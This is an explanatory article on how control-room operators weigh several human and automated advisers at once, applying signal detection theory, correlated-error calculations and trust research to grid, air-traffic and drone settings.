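# How operators monitor several human and automated advisers at once, and what this means for critical infrastructure

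## One operator and several sources of advice

In a control room, one person looks after more equipment than they can watch directly. Power-grid operators, air traffic controllers, security guards with a wall of cameras and crews of remote vehicles all work this way. Automated systems help by comparing readings with limits, raising alarms and, increasingly, recommending what to do. Colleagues also give their views, across the room or by telephone. The operator has to weigh all of this, sometimes within minutes, and makes the final decision.

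An aid is an automated system that assesses the state of something and reports it to the operator. A source is anything that gives the operator a judgement, whether an aid, a colleague or a raw sensor reading. A channel is one thing the operator monitors, such as a gauge, a camera feed or a power line.

### A shift at a grid desk

TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a regional control room where a single desk receives information and advice from about ten sources. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, reports on two half-shifts there and the work of eight operators. Each operator has six screens and a view of a shared display wall. The screens show raw readings of load and voltage, an alarm list, load forecasts, electricity prices, weather, maintenance schedules and GridOptions, an AI tool that recommends ways to reroute power. Operators also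 speak by telephone with power producers, maintenance teams and other operators.

During one incident, an operator notices that the load on a connection has risen to 110% of its planned limit. Operators sometimes allow 100–120% for a while, because the limit is normally set at half the physical capacity so that the remaining equipment can carry the load if one component fails. He prepares a backup plan and checks the forecast, which shows no congestion. Then the load reaches 120% and the alarms go off. He simulates two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieves the line enough. Paying a producer to generate less would take too long. So he isolates a section of the network, which removes the overload but leaves the grid without its usual backup, and passes the switching sequence to a regional manager. He then arranges for two producers to cut their output. While he waits, he searches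 the forecasting software and finds the cause: a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 megawatts.

GridOptions plays no part in this account, and it probably would have helped little, because it takes its data from the same forecasting software that had forecast zero for the plant. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes it as a tool for planning for later the same day or the next day. Viebahn et al. (2025) count it among the first AI decision aids in any transmission control room. NESO, the British system operator, found similar, partly developed tools in use at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, offers a trial version of a language-model assistant that sorts grid alarms, explains them and now suggests basic actions.

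Suppose that in the Dutch incident, with the line still at 110%, a colleague in the neighbouring region phones to say that a plant there is running harder than planned, and an AI system recommends leaving the network as it is. The raw reading and the colleague's call suggest trouble, while the silent alarm, the clean forecast and the AI recommendation favour doing nothing. That is three sources against two, but the forecast and the recommendation rest on the same wrong figure, so they count as one, and the alarm is silent only because it does not sound at 110%.

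### Parallel aids and redundant sources

The sources at the desk are arranged in two ways, which pose different problems. Parallel aids each monitor a different channel, as when each power line has its own overload alarm. Redundant sources all give information about the same event, as the reading, the forecast, GridOptions and the caller do in the example above.

Parallel aids monitor different things, so they cannot contradict one another. An alarm on one line and silence on the next may both be right. Each additional aid adds coverage but also alarms, and the operator has to decide where to look first. When redundant sources, which monitor the same thing, contradict one another, the operator has to decide which to believe. Another redundant source adds no coverage and helps only if it is sometimes right when the others are wrong, which is why correlated errors (the tendency of two sources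 to be wrong on the same occasions) matter so much here.

Findings on trust may not apply across the two arrangements either. Suppose a study of parallel aids finds that one bad gauge alarm makes operators doubt all the other gauge alarms. A designer could not predict from this what the same operators would do with two opposite judgements of one gauge, where each source is also a check on the other.

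Murray (1995), in *Human-Machine Interaction With Multiple Autonomous Sensors*, tested both arrangements in one experiment. Six laboratory staff looked at images from up to three simulated security robots and marked on a floor plan where intruders stood. Responses took 16.59 seconds on average when every image showed a different intruder, and 8.53 seconds when all the images showed the same intruder from different angles. Murray had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people would need extra time to work out that several pictures showed one figure. The gap includes marking time as well as thinking time, since three intruders need three marks on the plan and one intruder needs only one. The redundant images also all agreed, which is the easiest case for an operator. Even so, a staffing estimate based on one arrangement could be badly wrong for the other.

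### The basic terms

Signal detection theory provides the terms for judging any source of advice. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together, which is an advantage for mixed teams. The standard theory sorts the state of the world into event and no event, and usually sorts the source's answers into yes and no. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as an event. The word "overload" is not precise enough, because the Dutch operator tolerated 110% and acted at 120%. In the examples below, an event is an overload that needs action. The examples use invented figures of 1,000 line checks, with 10 such overloads among them.

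| Term | Meaning | Example at the grid desk |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The source reports a real event | The alarm sounds and the line does need relief |
| Miss | The source does not report a real event | A line needs relief and the alarm stays silent |
| False alarm | The source reports an event and there is none | A faulty meter sets off the alarm on a lightly loaded line |
| Base rate | How often the event occurs among all the occasions | 10 overloads in 1,000 checks, or 1% |
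| Threshold | How much evidence the source needs before it reports an event | The alarm sounds at 120% load and not at 110% |
| Predictive value | The share of an aid's alarms that are real events | Of 28 alarms, 8 concern real overloads, or 29% |
| Trust | The operator's attitude to a source, which researchers usually measure by rating | The operator gives the alarm six points out of seven |
| Compliance | Acting when an aid raises an alarm | The alarm sounds and the operator opens the network map |
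| Reliance | Refraining from action or checking when an aid is silent | No alarm sounds, so the operator turns to the maintenance schedule and leaves the line loads unread |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Sensitivity, or d', measures how well the source distinguishes events from non-events, regardless of its threshold.

Trust and behaviour need separate names because an operator may trust an aid but lack the time to use it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that it is useful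 because false alarms reduce compliance, whereas misses reduce reliance, so one can fall without the other.

Definitions of reliance vary. Lee and See use the word for any dependence on automation, and some experimenters use it for how often the operator's answer matches the aid's. That measure is better called agreement rate, and it can be high even for operators who never look. If an alarm sounds 28 times in 1,000 checks, an operator who answers "no overload" every time will agree with it 97% of the time.

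### The alerted monitor

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, gave the field its basic model of how a person and an automatic detector work together. The detector monitors the process and alerts the person when the evidence passes its threshold. As the alerted monitor, the person may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. The person and the detector receive noisy evidence that partly overlaps.

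Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this threshold is not the best one for the detector and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors, and a busy operator cannot give every alert the same care.

A detector with a worse record on its own can give better results when paired with an operator, as the invented desk shows. At a low threshold, the detector catches 9 of the 10 overloads and raises 99 false alarms. At a high threshold, it catches 8 and raises 20 false alarms. If each miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the detector alone does better at the low threshold, with a total of 199 against 220. The operator at this desk has time to check 36 alarms, judges each of those correctly, and cannot tell in advance which are real. The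 low threshold produces 108 alarms, so the operator checks a third of them and finds 3 real overloads on average. The high threshold produces 28, so the operator checks them all and finds 8.

Real operators do not check alarms at random, so the size of the effect here is not meaningful. Its direction agrees with Sorkin and Woods's analysis, which Wickens and Colcombe interpret as showing that an operator with an aid may outperform an operator alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. The problem grows with several aids because each aid's threshold affects how much time the operator has for the others, so nobody can sensibly set the thresholds one by one.

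How well the operator and the alarm perform together also depends on what information each one monitors. An operator who checks an alarm against the same faulty meter that triggered it gains no independent evidence that the alarm is right. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of this overlap by having the person and the alarm monitor dependent, partly independent or fully independent information.

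The model only partly describes how operators work. The Dutch operator had seen the load at 110% and begun a plan before any alarm sounded. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes how air traffic controllers also monitor their sectors continually and act on hazards they detect themselves. When people who work this way don't visibly respond to an alert, they may have already dealt with the problem rather than neglected the alert.

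### Overuse and underuse

Overuse means following an aid, or assuming all is well because it gives no alert, when the operator's own check would have done better. Underuse means ignoring an aid that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley introduced these concepts as misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Lee and See give an example of overuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of underuse is from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

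According to Wickens and Colcombe, people are better off without an aid that gives fewer than about 75% correct answers, but they may go on depending on it. This figure is a poor guide for buying a grid alarm, because where only 1% of checks involve an overload, an alarm that never sounds is correct 99% of the time but misses every overload.

The rarity of dangerous events also explains much of the underuse. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that when a dangerous condition is very unlikely, most warnings are false, even from a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold. Operators then often respond slowly or not at all. This is hard to call irrational, but it will eventually lead them to miss a real event.

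Low use of a tool does not prove underuse. At Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, operators were sceptical of a new AI tool that recommended when to activate control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation and consumption in balance. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner reports that the operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and that the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid put into service an automatic version that activates the energy itself while operators check the results. This version is not an aid in the sense above, because the operator no longer makes the decision. Steiner does not compare the tool's early recommendations with the operators' own choices, so we cannot tell how much benefit the operators missed by rarely using it.

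An operator with several sources of advice can rely too much on one and, as a result, too little on another. On 14 August 2003, about two hours before a blackout began to spread from northeastern Ohio, the alarm processor at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working. The operators did not suspect the failure for more than 90 minutes, although on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time. They took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was fine. Meanwhile, neighbouring organisations were giving them information about worsening conditions in FirstEnergy's network. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report of the North American reliability council, concludes that the operators would have been more receptive to this information if they had known that their alarms were not working.

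### From one aid to several

Research on the subject began with one person and one machine, in work that Wickens and Colcombe trace to Pollack and Madans (1964). Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automation leaves people to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, to call a more experienced operator or take over. *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (1989) tested the fear that a computer aid makes people less alert. Participants whose aid occasionally missed traffic problems detected those problems no less efficiently than people without an aid.

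Researchers still add support to a single desk and measure the total effect. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in four groups of 23 with different levels of support. The best-equipped group had an AI aid. Such a design can measure what an AI aid adds to the other support, but it doesn't show how an operator weighs two aids that disagree.

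Few studies have examined several aids at once, probably in part because there are many possible outcomes and the most important ones are the rarest. One aid that answers yes or no about one kind of event gives four possible outcomes, two redundant aids give eight, and five give 64. If two independent aids each miss one event in ten, both miss the same event once in a hundred, and at a base rate of 1% that happens once in 10,000 checks. Experimenters deal with this by making events common (about half the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's study were on a conflict course), but that changes the conditions that shape trust. Control rooms are also hard to get into, and until recently few of them had several AI aids to observe.

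Murray warned in 1995 that estimates scaled up from one source can be too optimistic and can lead designers to give one person too many systems.

Anyone setting up or assessing a monitoring post needs to work in this order. The first step is to measure how good each source is and how much the sources' errors overlap, because trust is too high or too low only in relation to how good a source is. The second is to test how operators trust the sources, including whether one poor aid lowers trust in the others and what happens when a colleague contradicts a machine. The designer can then choose how to show several judgements together, and set the alarms so that the operator has time to deal with all of them. After that, real operators have to try the whole arrangement under realistic conditions. Measurement has to continue once the post is in service, since a change in the equipment, the base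 rate or an aid's software can make the earlier figures wrong.

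## Calculating how much each source adds

The hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate are enough to start with for a source that answers yes or no. A supplier's accuracy figure cannot replace them, because it depends on how many real events were in the supplier's test.

This section uses illustrative figures for an aid at the grid desk that watches a line for overloads needing action. Such overloads are present in 1% of checks (the base rate). The aid reports 95% of them (the hit rate) and also sounds in 5% of the checks without one (the false-alarm rate). In 10,000 checks, it therefore reports 95 of the 100 overloads and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900.

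### Measuring one source

Signal detection theory assumes that each check yields some amount of evidence, such as an estimated load. The evidence varies from check to check in a bell curve even when nothing is wrong, and an overload moves the whole curve upwards. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The threshold is a point on the same scale. The two rates are enough to work out both:

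d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. The grid aid therefore has a d' of 3.29. A d' of 0 would mean that the aid was no better than chance. The second figure, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. It is 0 for the grid aid, and a positive value would mean that it takes more evidence to trigger the aid.

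As Landy explains in *Signal detection theory*, d' measures a source's ability separately from its preference for answering yes, which c measures. Suppose an engineer makes the grid aid stricter by raising c from 0 to 0.8. Its d' stays at 3.29, but the hit rate drops to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.7%. Someone could wrongly conclude that the aid had become worse from the hit rate alone, or better from the false-alarm rate alone.

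Predictive value also depends on the base rate. At the original setting, the aid sounds 590 times in 10,000 checks and 95 of those alarms are real, so an alarm means a 16% chance of an overload. At the stricter setting, 80 of about 151 alarms are real, or 53%, but the aid misses 15 more of every 100 overloads.

Predictive value depends on the base rate, so a value measured in one place is a poor guide to the value in another. In an experiment from Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), half of the items were faulty and 90% of the better aid's alarms were correct. If only 1% of the items were faulty and the aid had the same d' and threshold, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

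The counts for these formulas come from a log, which is often incomplete. Staff seldom investigate cases that raise no alarm, so a missed event is recorded only if somebody discovers it another way. This makes the measured hit rate too high. To correct for it, staff can check a random sample of these cases against later evidence, such as the settled meter data.

Rare events also leave the hit rate uncertain. An aid that caught 19 of 20 overloads has a measured hit rate of 95%, but the true rate could be between about 75% and nearly 100%, which puts d' between about 2.3 and 4.7. At a base rate of 1%, it takes about 2,000 checks to collect 20 overloads. A perfect hit rate is a separate problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, deal with this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false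 alarms and correct silences), so that ten hits out of ten count as 95%.

### Two aids on the same line

Suppose a second aid with the same rates monitors the same line. The two are easiest to combine using odds. Before any alarm, the odds of an overload are 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely when there is an overload as when there isn't (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19. This gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%.

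If the two aids' errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or a 78% chance of an overload. The errors are independent if, among the overloads, a miss by one aid makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among the quiet checks. A silence divides the odds by 19, so one alarm and one silence return the chance to 1%, where it was before either aid reported.

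They cancel exactly only because the two aids are equally good and both have a c of 0. If the silent aid were the stricter version with the 80% hit rate, its silence would be weaker evidence, because it misses one overload in five. That silence would divide the odds by only about 5 and leave the chance of an overload at nearly 4%.

At the other extreme, when two aids always err together, the second alarm adds no information. Real pairs fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes an error correlation, r, of 0.5, which means that half of the random variation in each aid's evidence comes from a shared cause.

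| Result in 10,000 checks | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 115 times, 78% real | 212 times, 43% real | 590 times, 16% real |
| Only one sounds | 950 times, 1% real | 756 times, 1% real | Never |
| Both miss an overload | 0.25 times | 1.2 times | 5 times |

If the correlation is 0.5, more than half of double alarms are false, so an operator who treats each one as 78% certain will trust them too much. Both aids will also miss the same event about five times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the second aid was probably bought to prevent such misses.

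Tracking how often the two aids agree would not reveal the problem. The independent pair agrees in 90.5% of checks and the correlated pair in 92.4%. These rates are close because most checks have nothing to detect, and most of the agreement comes from both aids correctly staying silent.

When both independent aids sound, 78% of the alarms are real, but an operator who acts only on these joint alarms leaves nearly 10 of the 100 overloads unanswered, compared with 5 for a single aid. Acting when either aid sounds leaves almost no overload unanswered, but it produces 1,065 alarms, of which 9% are real, and the number of alarms would multiply on a desk with many lines.

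### Combining graded judgements

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same for a load just above the threshold as for one far above it. If the sources report how strong their evidence is, the operator can do better. For independent sources, the best possible combination has

d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂² + ...)

and reaches it by giving each source a weight proportional to its own d'. Two independent grid aids with a d' of 3.29 would reach 4.65 together.

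The operator is also a source. Suppose that, from the raw readings alone, the operator detects 80% of overloads with a 20% false-alarm rate, which gives a d' of 1.68. Combining the operator with one grid aid gives a best possible d' of 3.70, a modest improvement on the aid's own 3.29. The exact weights matter little here, since equal weights would still give 3.52. They matter more when one source is poor. If a source with a d' of 0.5 is combined with the grid aid at equal weights, the result is 2.68, clearly worse than the aid alone. With two independent sources, equal weighting improves on the stronger source alone only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the stronger one's d'.

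Sorkin and Dai published the general rule in 1994, and Sorkin, Hays and West tested it on groups of people in *Signal detection analysis of group decision making* (2001). Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report to the US Air Force, gives the formula for any number of sources, m, whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another:

d' of the group = √[m × s² / (1 − r) + m × M² / (1 + (m − 1) × r)]

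M is the mean of the sources' d' values and s² is their variance. If r is 0, this turns into the root of the summed squares above. If all the sources are equally good, s² is 0 and the formula shortens to

d' of the group = d' × √(m / (1 + (m − 1) × r))

The next table gives the factor by which m equal sources multiply the d' of one.

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
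| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 |

In Sorkin's model, each source has some noise of its own and some that it shares with the others, and r is the shared noise as a fraction of the total. Averaging over more sources reduces the separate noise towards zero but does not reduce the shared noise. At r = 0.5, a second source therefore improves d' by 15%, compared with a 41% improvement if the two were independent. Ten such sources do no better than two with a correlation of 0.1, and no number of them can do better than two independent ones. The same limit applies to a panel of AI models that votes on each event.

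Correlation between two sources can make the weaker one worthless. Sorkin's weights are d'₁ − r × d'₂ for the first source and d'₂ − r × d'₁ for the second. If the operator reads the same meter as the grid aid and r is 0.5, the operator's weight is 1.68 − 0.5 × 3.29, or about 0.04. The best possible d' for the two together is then 3.29, the same as the aid's alone. If the operator were slightly worse or the correlation slightly higher, the operator's weight would be negative. The operator's reading would then be useful only for estimating the shared noise and subtracting it from the aid's figure, which people seem unlikely to do during a shift.

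Most aids still give only a yes or a no, so the best an operator can do is adjust how much evidence they require from their own reading. *Online Supplement 1*, which accompanies a 2025 study described below, shows how. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal threshold lies ln((1 − p) / p) / d' above the midpoint, where p is the chance of an event given what the aid has just reported and d' is the operator's own sensitivity. For the operator with a d' of 1.68, the threshold is 2.7 above the midpoint with no aid, 1.0 after an alarm and 4.5 when the aid gives no alarm. Even after an alarm, the operator should require more than neutral evidence, because 84% of the alarms are false. If misses are worse than false alarms, all three thresholds are lower.

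The supplement also quotes a short formula by Meyer and Kuchar for the result, which assumes that the designer has set the aid's threshold to suit the pair:

best d' with a yes-or-no aid ≈ √(d'₁² + d'₂² − 0.3 × d'₁ × d'₂)

For the grid aid and the operator, this comes to about 3.46. They could reach 3.70 with graded evidence, so reporting only yes or no lowers the result by 0.24.

### Estimating shared errors from a log

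To estimate the correlation between two aids' errors, an analyst needs cases that both aids judged and for which somebody later established the truth. The aids may raise alarms for the same event minutes apart, so the analyst has to choose a time window within which two alarms count as one case.

Next, the analyst separates the events from the non-events and looks at each group on its own. A correlation over all the checks together is misleading, because two good aids will agree simply by being right. Among the 9,900 quiet checks in the example, each aid raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both should do so in 0.25% of them, or about 25 times. Suppose the log shows 121. The correlation between the two columns of yes-or-no answers is then

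(joint rate − rate₁ × rate₂) / √(rate₁ × (1 − rate₁) × rate₂ × (1 − rate₂))

which is (1.22% − 0.25%) / 4.75%, or about 0.2. This looks harmless, but it is the r = 0.5 case from the first table. The formulas for graded judgements use the correlation of the underlying evidence, and cutting that evidence into yes and no at a strict threshold makes the correlation look smaller. Statistical packages can convert one into the other under the name of tetrachoric correlation. If both aids store a score as well as an alarm, it is simpler and more precise to correlate the scores, still within the quiet checks and within the events separately.

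Joint misses are much harder to estimate than joint false alarms. In 100 overloads, the expected number of joint misses is 0.25 if the aids are independent and 1.2 if r = 0.5, and even at r = 0.5 there is a 29% chance that the log contains none. A log of 100 overloads with no joint misses is therefore poor evidence that the second aid will catch what the first one misses. Planting test events provides more data, but only on errors that arise after the point where the tester feeds them in. For example, a simulated overload fed in after the meter will not show what happens when the meter fails.

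One broken instrument can also produce a hundred joint false alarms in a night. The analyst should count them as one episode because they come from a single shared failure. Counting them separately would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

The equipment list often reveals shared weaknesses before the log does. Two aids that take their readings from one sensor share its noise, drift and outages, much as GridOptions would have shared the forecast's error at the Dutch desk. If two models are trained on the same data, and those data omit or mislabel examples of a rare fault, both models will probably fail on that fault, even if their designs differ. Products from one supplier may have the same preprocessing, default thresholds or underlying model, and may receive the same faulty update on the same day. Even two different suppliers may have bought the same key component from a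 third.

People can also share errors with machines. A colleague who has seen the aid's answer before giving an opinion is no longer independent of the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer advise pairing a person with an aid only if the two use different information or judge it differently. Otherwise, they would give the task to whichever is better.

### How much of this people achieve

The figures so far assume an operator who weighs everything perfectly. Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people fall short of this ideal. Their participants judged whether an image of random dots contained more blue or more orange. The dominant colour made up about 52% of the image. In three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people, each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid. The instructions stated, truthfully, that the aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3. The aid gave its answer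 before the image appeared, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

The aid raised d' by 0.54 on average over the three experiments. Using it optimally would have raised d' by about 1.54, so participants obtained roughly a third of the available benefit. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven simple rules for combining the two judgements. The table shows how much higher or lower d' would have been under each rule than participants achieved.

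| Rule | Difference in d' |
|---|---|
| Weight both graded judgements by their quality | +1.00 |
| Weight both graded judgements equally | +0.92 |
| Shift one's own threshold by the ideal amount after a yes or a no | +0.69 |
| Answer yes if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is better | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Follow the aid in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

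Most participants would have done better simply to copy the aid.

Participants also made little or no use of the aid's graded evidence. In the first and third experiments, the aid displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, and in the second it showed only the colour. The improvement was 0.48, 0.58 and 0.55 respectively, so removing the number did no detectable harm. However, participants had been told only that a higher number meant stronger evidence, not how the numbers were distributed. This is therefore evidence against displaying a bare score, but a well-explained one might still help.

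Two accounts fit the data about equally well. Either people shift their threshold in the right direction after hearing from the aid, but only about half as far as they should, or they defer to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first account, because the second fits only if that share ranges from zero to 100% across people. The difference matters in practice because people who shift their threshold overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while people who defer at a fixed rate overrule it just as readily when they are unsure.

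Other tasks have given similar results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, which also used a 93% reliable aid, performance came closest to the level expected if people followed the aid in half of disagreements. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found that people performed close to the level of the least efficient rules, this time when deciding whether two photographs showed the same face.

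Better aids do not close the gap between actual and ideal performance. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people a detection task and varied both its difficulty and the reliability of the aid from person to person. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improved or as their own judgement became less useful. A buyer who pays for a more sensitive aid should therefore expect only part of its improvement to show up in operators' performance.

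Bartlett and McCarley suggest using the rule that came closest in their experiments as a rough forecast. Under this rule, the operator follows the aid in a share of disagreements equal to the aid's reliability. With the grid aid, the hit rate would be 95% × 95% + 5% × 80%, or 94%, and the false-alarm rate would be 6%, which gives a d' of about 3.15. The half-and-half rule from the baggage study gives 2.30. Under either rule, the operator and the aid together would do worse than the aid alone, although perfect use of the aid's yes-or-no answers would bring them to 3.46. These forecasts are rough because the two colours were equally common in the dot experiments, and an operator who meets an overload once in a hundred checks may treat the aid quite differently.

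Feedback can recover a good part of the loss. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort intact from faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had a d' of 1.79. With an aid whose d' was 2.6, those who received no feedback in the main test reached 2.0, which was not reliably better than working alone. Those who were told after each decision whether they were right reached 2.48. All of them had received feedback in training, so the benefit came from continuing it. A grid operator rarely learns so quickly whether a decision was right, and after a preventive switching action may never find out whether the overload would have happened.

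The other half of the students had a weak aid, with a d' of 1.05, which made them worse. Using it, they scored 1.60 without feedback and 1.61 with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored the aid. In theory, this is slightly too strong, because ideal use would have raised the students' d' to about 1.9 if the aid's errors were independent of their own. But the possible gain was about 0.15 and the actual loss was nearly 0.2, so the advice is sound for anyone choosing equipment.

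In these experiments, the person and the aid mostly had separate evidence. Elvers and Elrif varied how much the person's information overlapped with the alarm's, as well as the threshold of each, and gave participants an easy or difficult tracking task to do at the same time. The combined sensitivity of the person and alarm fell as their information overlapped more. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which they thought was more realistic.

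People seem to do much better with several graded opinions than with one aid. In Sorkin's project, participants looked at a noisy graphical display and then received estimates from 3 to 17 simulated team members whose errors were independent. The weights they gave these estimates and their own were close to ideal. Real teams of 5 to 15 people also combined their members' judgements well. In some conditions, the square of their d' was at least 80% of the square of the ideal d', while a rough calculation from Bartlett and McCarley's average rates gives about 50% for people with one aid. The real teams lost some performance as they grew, which Sorkin attributes to each member trying a little less hard.

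McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise reports that people with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. The form of the advice may partly explain this. Sorkin's participants saw estimates of the same kind as their own, whereas an aid's yes or no, or a score on an unfamiliar scale, is harder to compare with one's own impression. This is a guess, because the experiments did not vary the form of the advice separately.

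People who weight independent opinions well do not weight correlated ones equally well. In *Is There a Decision Bias For Information From Internally Consistent Sources?*, Luan, Sorkin and Itzkowitz (2002) showed people two sources with the same overall d', each made up of four simulated advisers. The advisers in one source were independent, while those in the other were individually better but partly correlated. For example, four independent advisers with a d' of 1 have a combined d' of 2, as do four advisers with a d' of 1.58 and a correlation of 0.5. Participants first judged the display for themselves, then saw all eight estimates, and earned money for a correct final answer.

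Participants gave more weight to the source with the correlated advisers, mainly when the two sources disagreed. Sorkin describes the bias as small but highly significant. *Weighting Information from Outside Sources* (Luan and Sorkin, 2004) confirmed it in a fuller series of three experiments. The favoured advisers were both more consistent and individually better, so it is unclear from the comparison which quality attracted people. Either preference would cause trouble at a desk where several tools draw on one forecast. The tools will tend to agree with one another, and the operator is likely to give their agreement too much weight when an independent source contradicts them.

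All these measures concern correct answers, but advice also takes time to read. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, measured speed in two experiments with 36 students each, who classified shapes as circles or ellipses. One aid was right 82% of the time and another only 50%. The measure compares response times with and without an aid:

C(t) = ln(share of unaided answers given by time t) / ln(share of aided answers given by time t)

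If C is 1, the aid makes no difference. If people give half of their unaided answers and 60% of their aided answers within 600 milliseconds, C is 1.36, which means the aid has sped them up.

In the first experiment, participants worked with one aid per session. Correct advice made them no more efficient overall than working alone, and wrong advice slowed them down when the task was easy. In the second, trials with the good aid, the poor aid and no aid came in random order, and wrong advice reduced efficiency regardless of which aid gave it or how hard the task was. The good aid still improved accuracy on the difficult shapes. Each decision took about a second, so the delay may be trivial for an operator who has ten minutes to reroute power, but it could matter to a screener or an air traffic controller.

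Mixing the aids also seems to have made it harder for participants to tell them apart. Each aid had its own picture on the screen, but when Zhang and colleagues analysed correct and wrong advice separately, the aid's reliability no longer had a clear effect on speed or accuracy. The researchers suggest that participants focused on checking each piece of advice and did not learn how reliable each aid was.

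## Whether one poor aid lowers trust in the others

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to have trouble telling two aids apart, and this could do more damage when aids work in parallel. If one faulty overload alarm makes a grid operator doubt the alarms on 39 other lines, the operator will waste time checking healthy lines or respond late when a working alarm signals a real overload.

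Operators have component-specific trust when they judge each aid on its own record, and system-wide trust when they treat several aids as one system, so that one aid's errors change their trust in the others. Researchers use the terms "pull-down effect" or "contagion" when a poor aid lowers trust in the good ones.

An operator can notice which aid is poor and still lose trust in the good ones. Suppose an operator rates their trust in each of four alarms at 80 out of 100. One alarm starts making errors, and its rating falls to 40 while the others fall to 70. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any such loss of trust in the good aids as system-wide trust. To detect it, a researcher has to compare ratings of the good aids with ratings of the same aids when there is no poor one beside them, because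 a gap between the ratings of good and poor aids shows only that people noticed the difference.

### Evidence for component-specific trust

Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or by hand. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, and the other two worked perfectly. As Lopez and colleagues describe the results, trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same. These subsystems acted on the plant themselves, so they were not aids in the sense used here, but participants still had to decide which ones to leave on automatic.

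The main strength of this work is that participants came back for several sessions over several days, whereas most experiments on the question last about an hour. Lopez and colleagues know of only three multi-day studies, the two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. System-wide trust may therefore be a beginner's strategy that people give up as they get to know each machine. However, experience may not be the whole explanation, because the pasteurisation plant also differed from later experiments in other ways, such as letting participants take over a subsystem by hand.

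A study of fighter pilots gives some support to the idea that experience matters. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on an experiment by Lyons, Mator and colleagues in which 13 experienced pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly. The faulty drone increased the pilots' mental workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones.

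In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report this before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack an important ground target, which gave the researchers a measure of behaviour alongside the ratings.

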